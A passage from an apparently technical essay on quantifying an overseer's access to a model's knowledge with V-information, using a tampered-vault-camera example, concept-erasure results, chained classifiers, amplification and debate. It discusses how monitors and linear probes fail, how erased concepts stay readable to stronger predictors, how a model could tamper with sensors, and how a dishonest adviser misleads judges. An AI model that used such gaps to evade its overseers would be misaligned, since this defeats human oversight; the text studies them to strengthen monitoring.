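If both families include a predictor that outputs the true overall frequencies of Y, the losses without evidence cancel. This leaves H_V(Y|X) − H_U(Y|X), the extra loss the overseer incurs as the weaker reader. This difference can be negative only if V contains a predictor that U lacks, for instance when the overseer is a guard who knows the building and the stronger reader does not.

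The result depends heavily on U. If U contains every possible predictor, the remainder includes information hidden by a cipher that no real overseer could break. A trained probe is a more useful choice, but it may succeed partly by making its own inferences from the model's input, so the remainder is not necessarily knowledge that the model has.

Gekhman and colleagues compared two readers in this way. One scored answers by the probabilities that a language model gives to words, and the other was a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. Across three models, the classifier's score averaged 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

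Their two readers differ in what they read as well as in what they can do. Writing A for activations and R for a model's reports, one can separate the two differences:

I_U(A→Y) − I_V(R→Y) = [I_U(A→Y) − I_V(A→Y)] + [I_V(A→Y) − I_V(R→Y)]

The first bracket is the difference in ability and the second is the difference in evidence. If a person cannot use raw activations to predict Y, I_V(A→Y) is zero and the second bracket is negative or zero, so replacing the reports with activations could not help and might do harm.

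Subtracting one family's usable information from another's gives a meaningful remainder only if both families predict the same thing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* estimates how much usable information product listings on the marketplace Etsy give to people and to language models. After the release of ChatGPT, the machine-usable information rose by 0.143 bits, while the human-usable information changed by −0.015 bits, which is indistinguishable from zero. Subtracting these figures would not give a remainder, because the human figure concerns people's own choices about the listings and the machine figure concerns an AI agent's choices.

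### A tampered camera

Suppose the vault's system tampers with the camera in 10% of situations. Without evidence, the best prediction is always a 0.1 probability of tampering, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The stronger family U can identify every case of tampering from X, so it recovers all 0.469 bits.

The overseer's best predictor is cruder. It flags 20% of situations as suspicious, and tampering has a probability of 0.4 in these and 0.025 in the rest. (The figures agree with the base rate, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1.) The uncertainty is 0.971 bits in a flagged situation and 0.169 bits in an unflagged one, so

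H_V(Y|X) = 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.169 ≈ 0.329 bits

I_V(X→Y) = 0.469 − 0.329 ≈ 0.140 bits.

The overseer can use about 30% of the information, and the inaccessible remainder is 0.329 bits, or 70%.

Other measures give very different impressions of the same overseer. In 1,000 situations, the 200 flagged ones include 80 of the 100 cases of tampering, a detection rate of 80%. But only 40% of flagged situations involve tampering, so "no tampering" is still the likelier answer, and an overseer who has to pick one answer is right 90% of the time with or without the flag. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading a model's reasoning can raise the best monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information in nats that the reasoning adds to the prompt. Applied to the flag, the same bound would allow a gain of 44 percentage points, but the actual gain is zero.

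All of this assumes that the overseer makes the best use of the flag. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that under log loss, the actual benefit of an AI's advice equals its value to an ideal user minus a penalty for misusing it. The paper focuses on correlation neglect, which means treating sources as independent when they share evidence. In the vault, suppose two monitors read the same footage and always agree, but the overseer treats their reports as independent evidence. Two flags then raise the overseer's probability of tampering to 0.8, when it should be 0.4, and two clear reports lower it to 0.006, when it should be 0.025. The gain falls from 0.140 bits to about 0.01. If V contains the correct rule for combining the monitors, the fact still counts as 30% accessible, even though the overseer gains almost nothing from the reports.

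### Rare facts and thresholds

An event with a probability of 0.001 carries about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so an overseer who cannot detect it at all has a remainder of at most 0.011 bits. If the stronger reader is always right, an overseer who judges an evenly balanced fact correctly 999 times in 1,000 has the same remainder. The first overseer therefore passes any threshold in bits that the second passes, even if the rare event is the theft of the diamond.

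Dividing by the entropy of Y distinguishes the two overseers, giving 0% of the information for the blind one and 98.9% for the other. This works only if Y records nothing except whether the rare event happened. Suppose Y has three values: the vault door is open (probability 0.4995), the door is closed (0.4995), or someone has hacked the camera (0.001). An overseer who always reads the door correctly but mistakes a hacked camera for an ordinary open or closed door also has 98.9% of the information, so someone has to think of the dangerous fact and ask about it separately.

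Another approach is to make the event common in the data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* balances its two classes because large imbalances make estimates of usable information noisy. If half of all situations in the vault involved tampering, and the overseer's detection rate stayed at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 13%, the V-information would rise from 0.140 to about 0.35 bits, even though the overseer had not improved. The balanced figure is good for comparing overseers, but it describes a vault where tampering is five times as common as in the original.

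Statistics does not provide a threshold either. Gekhman and colleagues claim hidden knowledge only when the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. The test reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real gap, but with enough data even a trivial gap would pass it.

### Scoring single cases

One possible fix is pointwise V-information, which measures the gain or loss in a single case. The values for 1,000 situations at the vault are as follows.

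| Situation | Number | Probability given to the truth, without and with evidence | Pointwise V-information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, tampered | 80 | 0.1 → 0.4 | +2.00 |
| Flagged, not tampered | 120 | 0.9 → 0.6 | −0.58 |
| Not flagged, tampered | 20 | 0.1 → 0.025 | −2.00 |
| Not flagged, not tampered | 780 | 0.9 → 0.975 | +0.12 |

The pointwise values average 0.140 bits over all cases, which is the V-information by definition. Over the 100 cases of tampering, they average 1.2 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a reader who always knows whether tampering occurred. The overall average hides the 20 missed cases, in each of which the overseer loses 2 bits. Pointwise values also show what an overseer misses about rare events. Whenever the event with a probability of 0.001 happens, a blind overseer gains 0 bits and an all-knowing reader gains 9.97.

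The V-information of the tampered cases alone would be zero, not their average of 1.2 bits. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* explains that a predictor fitted to cases with only one label would have nothing left to predict. The pointwise values make sense only for predictors fitted to the whole distribution.

Computing pointwise V-information values requires the true answer, so they can help diagnose past cases but cannot warn about a new one. A very low value may also mean that the label is wrong. Among the sentences with the lowest values in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical judgements, was "Cynthia chewed.", which annotators had marked as ungrammatical but may well be grammatical. The values are also least consistent across models where usable information is scarce. Correlations between different models' values were above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs,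 but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, which has less usable information. This is a problem for oversight, where the facts of interest are barely accessible.

In SNLI, CoLA and a third dataset, predictions began to go wrong at about the same value, 0.5 bits, but that threshold does not apply to the vault. A flagged case of tampering there scores 2 bits, yet the overseer still thinks tampering is the less likely answer, because raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 2.32 bits.

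### Scoring decisions

The other repair is to measure how much the evidence improves the overseer's decisions. This idea is older than V-information. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces it to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, and credits Morris DeGroot with extending entropy and mutual information to any loss function. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Mutual information is valid in this sense because it equals the value of evidence to someone whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, but few overseers have that payoff.

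Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the lowest average loss without it minus the lowest average loss with it, for whatever loss the decision involves. Limiting the decision rules to those the overseer can follow gives a utility-based version of V-information. As before, subtracting the signal's value to the overseer from its value to a stronger reader gives a remainder. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) use such a difference in utility to compare two readers of the same text.

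Suppose that stopping a plan at the vault causes a loss of 1 unit and letting a tampered plan run causes a larger loss. The overseer should stop a plan whenever the probability of tampering times that larger loss exceeds 1.

| Damage from a tampered plan | Average cost without evidence | With the overseer's flag | With certain knowledge | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0% |
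| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 44% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

When the damage is 2, even a flagged plan is worth running. When it is 100, the overseer has to stop unflagged plans too, because a 2.5% chance of tampering is too high. The flag changes the overseer's decision only if the damage is between 2.5 and 40. The overseer has 0.140 bits in every row, so whether that is enough depends on how large the damage is.

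This version handles rare facts well, provided someone has assigned a loss to them. Suppose an event with a probability of 0.001 would do 10,000 units of damage, and stopping a plan loses 1 unit. A vault overseer who can't recognise the event has to stop every plan, losing 1 unit each time. A reader who can recognise it stops only the plans that would cause it, and loses 0.001 units on average. The usable information is the difference of 0.999 units, almost the overseer's entire loss, whereas under log loss it was only 0.011 bits.

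Measuring information by its effect on decisions ignores evidence that falls just short of changing one. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system that each detect 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the AI system err independently. If treatment requires a probability above one half, each source has no value alone by this measure, even though it removes about a third of the uncertainty when information is measured in bits. An overseer who tested monitors one at a time by their effect on decisions could therefore discard two that are valuable together. It is better to use bits when deciding which evidence to keep, and utility when deciding whether the overseer has enough of it.

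### Direct checking and transfer

The V-information definition improves in some ways on the informal notion, which has two rules, direct checking and transfer. It treats access as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no, and V specifies whose access is meant. It gives no credit for false answers, because log loss compares predictions with the truth.

The V-information definition deals less well with checking as an activity. If someone will toss a coin in front of the overseer tomorrow, the overseer can learn the result by waiting. Direct checking therefore makes the result accessible, but nothing available today has any V-information about it. To include such checks, X would have to contain the results of every test the overseer could carry out. The definition also fixes X from the start, so the accessible set no longer grows step by step. Adding each fact the overseer establishes to X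 and measuring again could restore that growth. Because computation can create usable information, the measured V-information could rise at every round even if each new fact followed logically from the old evidence.

Transfer is the more serious difference. V-information is defined by the best predictor in V for the fact in question, as if someone had searched V using the right answers. Transfer concerns a model whose trainers have answers only to other questions. In the vault, a realistic V may well contain the direct translator, the short program that translates the system's own variables into human terms. If it reports tampering perfectly, the V-information is the full 0.469 bits and tampering counts as accessible. But training on cases that people can judge may still produce the human simulator, which might always give tampering a probability of 0.025 in situations where it would leave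 no sign. Its average loss there would be 0.565 bits, about 0.1 bits worse than stating the base rate.

One could measure transfer by fitting the predictor to cases people can judge, then scoring it, without refitting, on cases they can't. The direct translator would score 0.469 bits and the human simulator −0.096, but we can't tell from the definition alone which of them training will produce. V would match the informal notion only if it were limited to predictors the overseer could find with the available labels, so its contents would depend on the training process as well as on computing power.

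## Choosing a predictor family that represents the overseer

In the vault example, V amounted to two invented detection rates. Applying the definition to a real overseer requires specifying a set of predictors that matches what that overseer can do. Candidates range from linear probes to people with an hour and a search engine. Each captures a real limit but misrepresents a human overseer in a different way.

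### Linear probes and small networks

A linear probe can weigh each activation and add up the results, but it can't let the meaning of one activation depend on another. *LEACE* (2023) makes this limit precise by proving that linear predictors do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same in every class. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality. Within a class, a linear predictor's average output equals its output at the class's average input. If all classes share the same average input, always predicting the output at that average cannot raise the loss, for any convex loss, including log loss.

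Linear probes detect only shifts in averages. Suppose a tampered sensor reports temperatures that swing widely around the usual average. If V contains only linear probes, the temperature carries no V-information about the tampering, but a guard who looks at a graph of the readings would notice at once. Linear probes can also overestimate what people can detect, since nobody can add up several thousand weighted activations by eye. A guard with a computer could run such a probe, so whether it belongs in V depends on the guard's tools.

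Small neural networks can combine evidence in ways that linear probes can't, and the number of hidden units sets how many intermediate features they can compute. Like linear probes with an intercept, they satisfy optional ignorance as long as training can change every weight. But a small network may need thousands of labelled examples to learn a rule that a person could follow after hearing it once. It may also pick up faint statistical patterns that no person would find. As Zhang and colleagues note, training may not find the best network in the family, so a measured value may be lower than the family's true value.

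### Hidden from one family, readable by another

Xu and colleagues used fair representation learning to test how much the choice of family matters. This technique turns people's data into features that should not reveal a sensitive attribute such as gender. Earlier methods train the features against a discriminator that tries to predict the attribute. Xu and colleagues point out that, under some assumptions, this minimises V-information for the discriminator's family but gives little indication of how much V-information remains for other families.

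They used three datasets. The sensitive attribute was gender in Adult, age in German (credit records), and 18 combinations of age and gender in Heritage (health records). They trained features against each of three predictor families, then attacked each set of features with every family. Two of the families were neural networks, with two and three layers. The paper's main text describes all three as neural networks, but its appendix defines the third as a vote among training examples, weighted by distance from the new case.

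Each attacker usually extracted the least information from features trained against its own predictor family. In one case, a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857 on features trained to defeat the vote. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The weighted vote does not strictly satisfy optional ignorance, because it cannot return the same arbitrary probability for every input. But it can get arbitrarily close to the overall frequencies by weighting all examples almost equally. If those frequencies are the baseline, this keeps its V-information from being negative.

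Later work on concept erasure, which edits a model's activations to remove a property, gives sharper evidence. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use V-information to define when an edit has succeeded. An edit h of the activations X ε-guards a concept Z against a family V if

I_V(h(X)→Z) < ε.

A guarded concept is therefore inaccessible to V in the sense that matters for oversight. *LEACE* introduces an erasure method of the same name that guards a concept against linear predictors while changing the activations as little as possible.

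Two recent papers used LEACE to hide a concept, then tested what stronger predictors could still recover. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, applied it to one layer of the image model DINOv2 to hide whether a bird photo had a land or water background. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied it to embeddings, the lists of numbers that image models compute from pictures. They used face photos, with four models and 85 pairs of attributes, and chest X-rays, where the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. The AUROC scores after erasure were as follows.

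| Concept | Linear predictor | Nonlinear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Background of bird photos (Fel and colleagues) | 0.59 | above 0.98 |
| Facial attributes, range of averages across four models (He and colleagues) | 0.54–0.55 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (He and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The linear scores for faces are slightly above 0.5 because LEACE equalises the averages only on the data used to fit it, where a linear probe scores exactly 0.5. An overseer who relied on linear probes would conclude that the facial attributes were nearly gone, even though a small network could still predict them well.

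In the bird photos, for example, land and water backgrounds have the same average activation after erasure, but the activations spread out around that average in different directions. A later layer can in effect multiply its inputs, which turns the difference in spread into a difference in averages. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

The choice of family also changes how much damage an edit appears to do. Hospitals might share the X-ray embeddings for diagnosing collapsed lungs, which are often treated with a chest tube. After He and colleagues erased information about the tube from the embeddings, a linear predictor's score for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

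Fel and colleagues propose a ladder of five tests for whether a concept is still readable: reusing the original probe, refitting a linear probe, fitting a nonlinear one, reading another layer, and using a different model. The first three tests enlarge V while X stays the same, whereas reading another layer changes X. In the last test, a separate model examines the input or output, so success does not show that the concept is readable inside the original model.

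Statistical independence doesn't depend on the choice of predictor family, because no predictor can recover a concept from activations that are independent of it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a network to produce representations that are independent of the concept but keep all other information. They prove that their method works if it achieves both aims exactly, but training on finite data is not guaranteed to do so, and they still test the results with nonlinear probes. Independence is also too strict a test of whether information is inaccessible to an overseer, because an encrypted message depends on its contents even though nobody can read it.

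### Programs with a time limit

Another approach, which Finzi and colleagues take from cryptography, is to limit how long a predictor may run but leave its form open. Cryptographers call a pseudorandom generator secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. This approach is attractive because a single result covers every algorithm and network architecture that runs within the time limit.

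Whether these programs satisfy optional ignorance depends on how long they may be. If a program reads x and prints a distribution P within the time limit, another program can store P and print it for every input in about the same time. This may fail if programs must also be short. For example, a very short program can copy a million-bit input and predict that Y will be identical to it, but a program that makes the same prediction without seeing the input would have to contain all million bits. The length limit hardly matters for yes-or-no facts, because P is then a single number.

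Polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the input, so it is a poor guide to what an overseer can do before a deadline. A fixed limit, such as 10¹⁵ steps, would fix this, but the family would still include programs that nobody knows how to write, such as a fast algorithm that mathematicians will only discover next century. The definition of security that Finzi and colleagues use goes further and gives the attacker an "advice string" for each input length, without requiring that anyone could find the string.

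The number of computational steps is also a poor measure of human effort. People need minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers but recognise a friend's face in under a second, even though recognising the face takes a computer far more operations.

### Weaker language models as stand-ins

A small language model is trained on a lot of human writing and can process written arguments, so it may resemble a person more closely than a probe does. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* provides some support for this. On datasets with plenty of usable information, such as the sentence pairs in SNLI, its pointwise measure of usable information correlated strongly with people's judgments of which cases were difficult. But a model could rank cases by difficulty much as people do and still extract far more or far less information from them.

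The amount of usable information also depends on the choice of model. Of four models fine-tuned on SNLI, BART-base extracted the most, followed by BERT-base, DistilBERT-base and GPT2-small. Nobody has a principled reason to say which of these is most like a human overseer.

One can also prompt a model without changing its weights. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) gives a model two prompts. One contains several worked examples followed by the new input, and the other has the same answers with every input left blank. The difference in the log-probability of the right answer between the two prompts estimates the pointwise usable information. This method is closer to how people use written instructions, and it needs only a few labelled examples.

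With frozen weights and a fixed prompt, nothing guarantees that the model can ignore its input. A misleading text could make its predictions worse on average, which would make the estimated V-information negative. Any family can be repaired by adding, for every distribution that a member can return, a predictor that always returns it. The repaired family satisfies optional ignorance, but it may no longer describe the model, which might be unable to ignore what it has read.

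When the overseer is a language model, as in automated monitoring, V can include the overseer itself, so no one has to ask how closely V resembles it. Someone still has to decide whether V should contain only the deployed model with its current prompt or every model that further prompting and fine-tuning could produce.

### People with fixed time and tools

There is no standard predictive family for people, but one possible version fixes a person, a set of tools, and an hour for each case. Each predictor is a set of written instructions, and its output is the probability the person states after following them. V contains every function the person could carry out in this way. It satisfies optional ignorance in theory, since an instruction could be "say 30% whatever you see".

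People often can't disregard what they have just read. They also give different answers to the same question on different days, whereas a predictor in the definition always returns the same distribution for the same input. Suppose a guard reviewing a real case of tampering assigns tampering a probability of 0.9 on half of all days and 0.5 on the rest. The guard's average loss is 0.58 bits, but the loss for the average probability, 0.7, is only 0.51 bits. Replacing a person's varying answers with their average therefore understates the person's average loss.

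People also learn from the cases they judge, so the predictor family changes during a long experiment. A person who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss. An experimenter could treat the person's answers as evidence and check how often each answer is right, but this measures what the person and a statistician can predict together.

The best instructions may also contain the insight the overseer lacks. Suppose tampering always makes the video's timestamp one second late. Any guard told to check the timestamp can detect every case, so the V-information is the full 0.469 bits. If nobody would have thought to check it, tampering is accessible only in the sense that a guard could detect it if told how. Excluding such instructions would require limiting V to those that the overseer's own organisation could write.

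It may be better to bracket the overseer than to look for one perfect family. Let V₁ contain only predictors that the overseer has been shown to carry out, such as a checklist, and let V₂ contain everything the overseer could conceivably do. If all the families include a predictor that returns the true overall frequencies, then

I_V₁(X→Y) ≤ I_overseer(X→Y) ≤ I_V₂(X→Y).

A high lower bound shows that a fact is accessible, and an upper bound near zero shows that it is not. In the vault example, a checklist that recovers 0.140 bits and an upper bound of 0.469 bits would show only that the guard can use between 30% and 100% of the information. The erasure results suggest that the gap between the bounds can be very wide. The upper bound is harder to justify, because one successful method proves access, but ruling access out requires a family that includes every method the overseer could use.

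### Readers who work in a chain

Organisations rarely rely on one reader. For example, one analyst might sort cases into categories, and another might decide from the category alone. A predictor family is closed under chaining if it contains the combined predictor whenever it contains both steps. Polynomial-time programs are closed under chaining, but programs with a fixed step limit are not, because two programs that each use all their steps take twice the limit when run in sequence.

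Ravfogel and colleagues studied chains of linear classifiers. They first prove that if the activations ε-guard a two-valued concept Z, then the yes-or-no answer Ŷ that a classifier passes on also carries less than ε of V-information about Z. The proof works for "discretised" log-linear predictors, which divide the activations with a straight boundary and output a fixed probability of δ on one side and 1 − δ on the other.

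The second reader can only pass on the first reader's answer, reverse it, or ignore it and always give the same answer. Each of these is equivalent to a discretised predictor that reads the activations directly and uses either the same boundary or none, so a single predictor in the family can already do anything the chain can.

The result does not carry over to ordinary log-linear predictors, which have 0 bits of V-information about the sign of the product in the earlier two-sign example. Suppose the first reader uses the linear rule from that example and says "yes" only if both signs are +1. A log-linear predictor that reads only this answer has 0.31 bits about the product, so V-information has increased even though the message is a single yes or no. This is consistent with the theorem, because discretised predictors that state probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 already have 0.79 bits about the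 product from the two signs.

With four possible answers, the chain can recover everything. The two signs place each case in one of four quadrants, and the product is positive in two opposite quadrants. Ravfogel and colleagues define a classifier with these four scores, where α is a large positive number:

α(a + b), α(−a + b), α(−a − b), α(a − b).

When both signs are +1, the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the first class scores highest. Each of the other quadrants likewise has its own highest-scoring class, so the classifier's answer identifies the quadrant. A second log-linear predictor, which receives the answer as four yes-or-no inputs, can put positive weights on the two quadrants where the product is positive and negative weights on the other two. As the weights grow in magnitude, its V-information approaches 1 bit.

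Each score is a linear function of the signs, so the scores are no more useful to a log-linear predictor than the signs were. The new information becomes usable when the classifier picks the highest score, which is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data that straight boundaries divide into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

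They also tested this on real data, using BERT's representations of short biographies. After they erased gender from the representations, log-linear models could predict it at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained two log-linear classifiers as a chain. With four to eight possible labels passing between them, the chain recovered almost all the information about gender.

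The first classifier in this experiment was trained to pass gender on. In a separate test with two labels, classifiers trained to predict people's professions leaked much less than classifiers trained to leak. So an organisation whose analysts use ordinary categories may not gain much by accident. But if its members can agree on categories that pass the information on, the family that represents the organisation has to include the whole chain, even when each member is only a linear classifier.

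### Amplification and the growing family

Iterated amplification builds such chains deliberately. V₀ is the family of predictors available to the unaided overseer, V₁ is the family available after one round of help, and so on. If the overseer can ignore the assistants, each family contains the one before. With a fixed baseline, V-information then cannot fall from one round to the next. A claim that information is accessible should therefore specify the round n at which I_Vₙ(X→Y) is measured.

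The rise can be sudden. Suppose an unaided overseer can read and multiply only two signs, and the fact in question is whether the product of eight independent random signs is positive. In each round, the overseer gives half of the signs to each of two assistants from the previous stage and multiplies their answers, which doubles the number of signs the team can read. After one round the team can read four signs, but any four of the eight are statistically independent of the full product, so the V-information is still 0 bits. After the second round the team can read all eight, and the V-information is 1 bit. Measurements before the second round would not have shown that the fact was about to become accessible.

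In this idealised picture, a limiting family does exist, and it contains every predictor that belongs to at least one stage. V-information never falls from one stage to the next and can't exceed the mutual information, so it approaches a limit.

However, the limit counts far too much information as accessible. Consider the encrypted order again, and suppose the RSA key is a 2,048-bit product of two primes. Anyone who finds one of the primes can decrypt the order. An overseer who can only do division could split the range of possible primes in half and give each half to an assistant, who would split it again. The smaller prime is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so after 1,024 rounds each assistant would have a single candidate to test. The team would have about 2¹⁰²⁴ members, and the encrypted order would count as accessible. The limiting value, like mutual information, would therefore ignore how much computation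 is needed to extract the information.

Real training would stop far short of this. The assistant is a network of limited size that imitates the team's answers, and it may get worse at some questions as it improves at others. If the overseer can no longer consult earlier versions of the assistant, the families are not nested, and the argument for a limit fails too.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proposes a different ideal, the score that a rater would give if "most fully informed". It also shows how cost can keep the rater from reaching that ideal. In its example, one piece of information would lead the rater to the better choice, worth 1 unit more than the alternative. A second piece cheaply refutes the first, and defending the first with a third costs 100 units. Nobody will pay 100 units to gain 1, so the rater never sees the information that would have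 helped most.

### Debate changes the evidence as well

Assistants in amplification extend what the overseer can do, but a debater also gives the overseer something to read. If T is the transcript of a debate, the overseer's usable information about Y is I_V((X,T)→Y). A transcript derived entirely from X adds no mutual information, but it can make a fact easier to read, as can the written reasoning that Anwar and colleagues studied. If the debaters have seen evidence that the overseer hasn't, the transcript may add mutual information too.

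We can model almost any helper as part of V or as a source of text in X. The choice matters because V-information uses the best predictor in V but takes X as given, so a helper inside V is assumed to cooperate perfectly. If the helper might be mistaken or dishonest, its words belong in X, and the distribution D has to reflect how it actually behaves.

How to interpret a debate experiment depends on whether the judge lacks evidence or ability. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most positive results come from settings where the judge can't see the source material. Debaters who quote from the hidden text give the judge evidence it lacks. When the judge has the same material as the debaters but is less capable, debate can do worse than having the judge answer directly.

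Jiang and colleagues studied this second kind of gap, using expert-level questions and judges weaker than the models advising them. The judges were 49.2% accurate with standard debate and 62.1% accurate with an alternative that lets the two models change their minds and search for the point on which they disagree. Their analysis suggests that accuracy could have improved without better judging. If the models usually agree in the end, the judge can accept their shared answer, and accuracy depends mainly on whether the models are right. The transcript then has high V-information even for a very weak judge, but only because the models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that they generally are, and say that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest model.

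A single adviser can mislead judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were less accurate than in debates, and human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Adding a transcript T can never reduce V-information if the predictor family can ignore T and still use X. These judges may have been unable to do that, or the adviser may have controlled which evidence they saw.

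The paper's own remedy is to make acceptance depend only on checks that each have a bounded chance of passing a false claim. Interactive proofs use the same idea: a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose that half of all claims are true, that true claims always pass, and that a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most one half. A false claim then passes ten independent checks with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, so knowing whether a claim passed all ten gives the overseer at least 0.99 bits of information about whether it is true.

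The bound on false claims holds no matter how cleverly the prover argues. V-information alone does not guarantee this, because it describes an average over one distribution of transcripts. But the prover can still refuse to help with true claims. If it does, those claims also fail the checks, and the 0.99 bits are no longer assured.

Interactive proofs also need something definite to check. In the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the verifier is too weak to run a computation but has a description of it. The paper leaves open the case where the verifier has no description, which it connects to training AI systems on tasks that people can't do themselves. A programmer's hunch that some code will be hard to maintain is an example of this case, since nobody can write down the computation that the hunch should match.

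## Separating what the model knows from what the overseer works out

A predictor family can also be too strong, because a powerful enough predictor can work out facts that the model itself never did. The alignment researcher Abram Demski illustrates this with dominoes. Suppose a model's activations record where each domino in a row is standing. If we count everything that anyone could infer from those activations as the model's knowledge, then the model also gets credit for knowing how the dominoes will fall.

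Let Y be whether the last domino falls when someone pushes the first. Suppose it falls half the time, and fails to fall only when a gap is too wide. A family U that can check every gap gets 1 bit of V-information about Y from the activations. But U could get the same bit from the photograph the model received as input, without using the model. This suggests measuring only what the activations add to the input.

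### Conditioning on the input

Hewitt and colleagues' conditional V-information does this. For a representation R and a baseline B that the predictor already has, it is

I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

Hewitt and colleagues estimate conditional V-information by training one probe on B and R together and another on B with zeros in place of R, then taking the difference in their losses. The older method compares a probe trained on R alone with one trained on B alone, which penalises R for lacking anything that B already supplies. Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, two on each floor. B gives the floor and R gives the side of the building, so each has 1 of the 2 bits and the older method gives R a score of 0. Conditional V-information gives R 1 bit, because someone who knows the floor still needs the side.

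When B is the model's whole input, the activations are a function of B, so the conditional mutual information is always zero. In the two-sign example, B is the pair (a, b), R is the product ab, and the fact to predict is whether ab is positive.

| Predictor family | Lowest loss from the signs (bits) | Lowest loss from the signs and the product (bits) | Conditional V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
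| Constant predictors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-linear predictors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Networks with one hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All predictors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A log-linear overseer gains the full bit from the model, because the model does a multiplication that the overseer cannot do. An overseer who can multiply gains nothing from the same computation. Conditional V-information therefore measures how much work the model's computation saves the overseer. It can rise and then fall as the predictive family grows, and a value of zero does not mean that the model lacks the fact.

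Conditioning solves the domino problem for U, which can already check the gaps in the photograph and so gets 0 bits from the activations. But the problem returns with a weaker reader. Suppose V can tell from a list of gaps whether the last domino will fall, but can't measure gaps in a photograph. Its loss is 1 bit with the photograph alone and zero once it also has activations that list the gaps. The conditional V-information is therefore 1 bit, even though the model only measured the gaps and V worked out whether the domino would fall. This value correctly measures how much the model helped, but it doesn't show whether the model knew the domino would fall. Adding the list of gaps to B brings the value back to zero, but someone first has to guess which intermediate facts the model has worked out.

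### Conditional probing in practice

Hewitt and colleagues' own 2021 experiments concerned grammar. Earlier work had found that information about grammar fades in the later layers of language models, and the team suspected that these layers mostly lose information about which word they represent. They used log-linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa to predict five properties: two kinds of part-of-speech tag, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence, named entities, and sentiment. The baseline was the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context.

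For the coarser part-of-speech tags in RoBERTa, the older method gives 0.219 bits at the fourth layer and 0.175 at the twelfth and last. Conditional V-information falls only from its eighth-layer peak of 0.227 bits to 0.219 at the last layer. Most of the information that the later layers lose is therefore available from the word itself. In ELMo, conditioning halved the gap between the two contextual layers for the same tags, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. It did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

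In theory, conditioning can never give a lower value than the older method, because a probe with both inputs can ignore B. But ELMo's first contextual layer has 0.17 bits about sentiment with conditioning and 0.18 without, so differences this small mean little. Because the baseline covers only one word while the activations depend on the whole sentence, the conditional values include evidence from neighbouring words as well as the benefit of the model's computation.

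*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies a similar idea to four well-known claims about what models represent. For each claim, Garg calculates a floor, the score obtainable from simple features of the input alone, such as short runs of letters. The floors and published probe scores for some of these claims are as follows.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
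| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Each Othello square as black, white or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Each Othello square as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

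Othello resembles the domino case, since the moves determine the board but someone has to work out which discs each move flips. Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc and ignores flips. A linear probe can't simulate flips either, so its score of 0.99 is good evidence that the model has computed them. The user-attribute probes are much less convincing, because they come from role-played conversations written to reveal the attribute, and a classifier run on the text does about as well.

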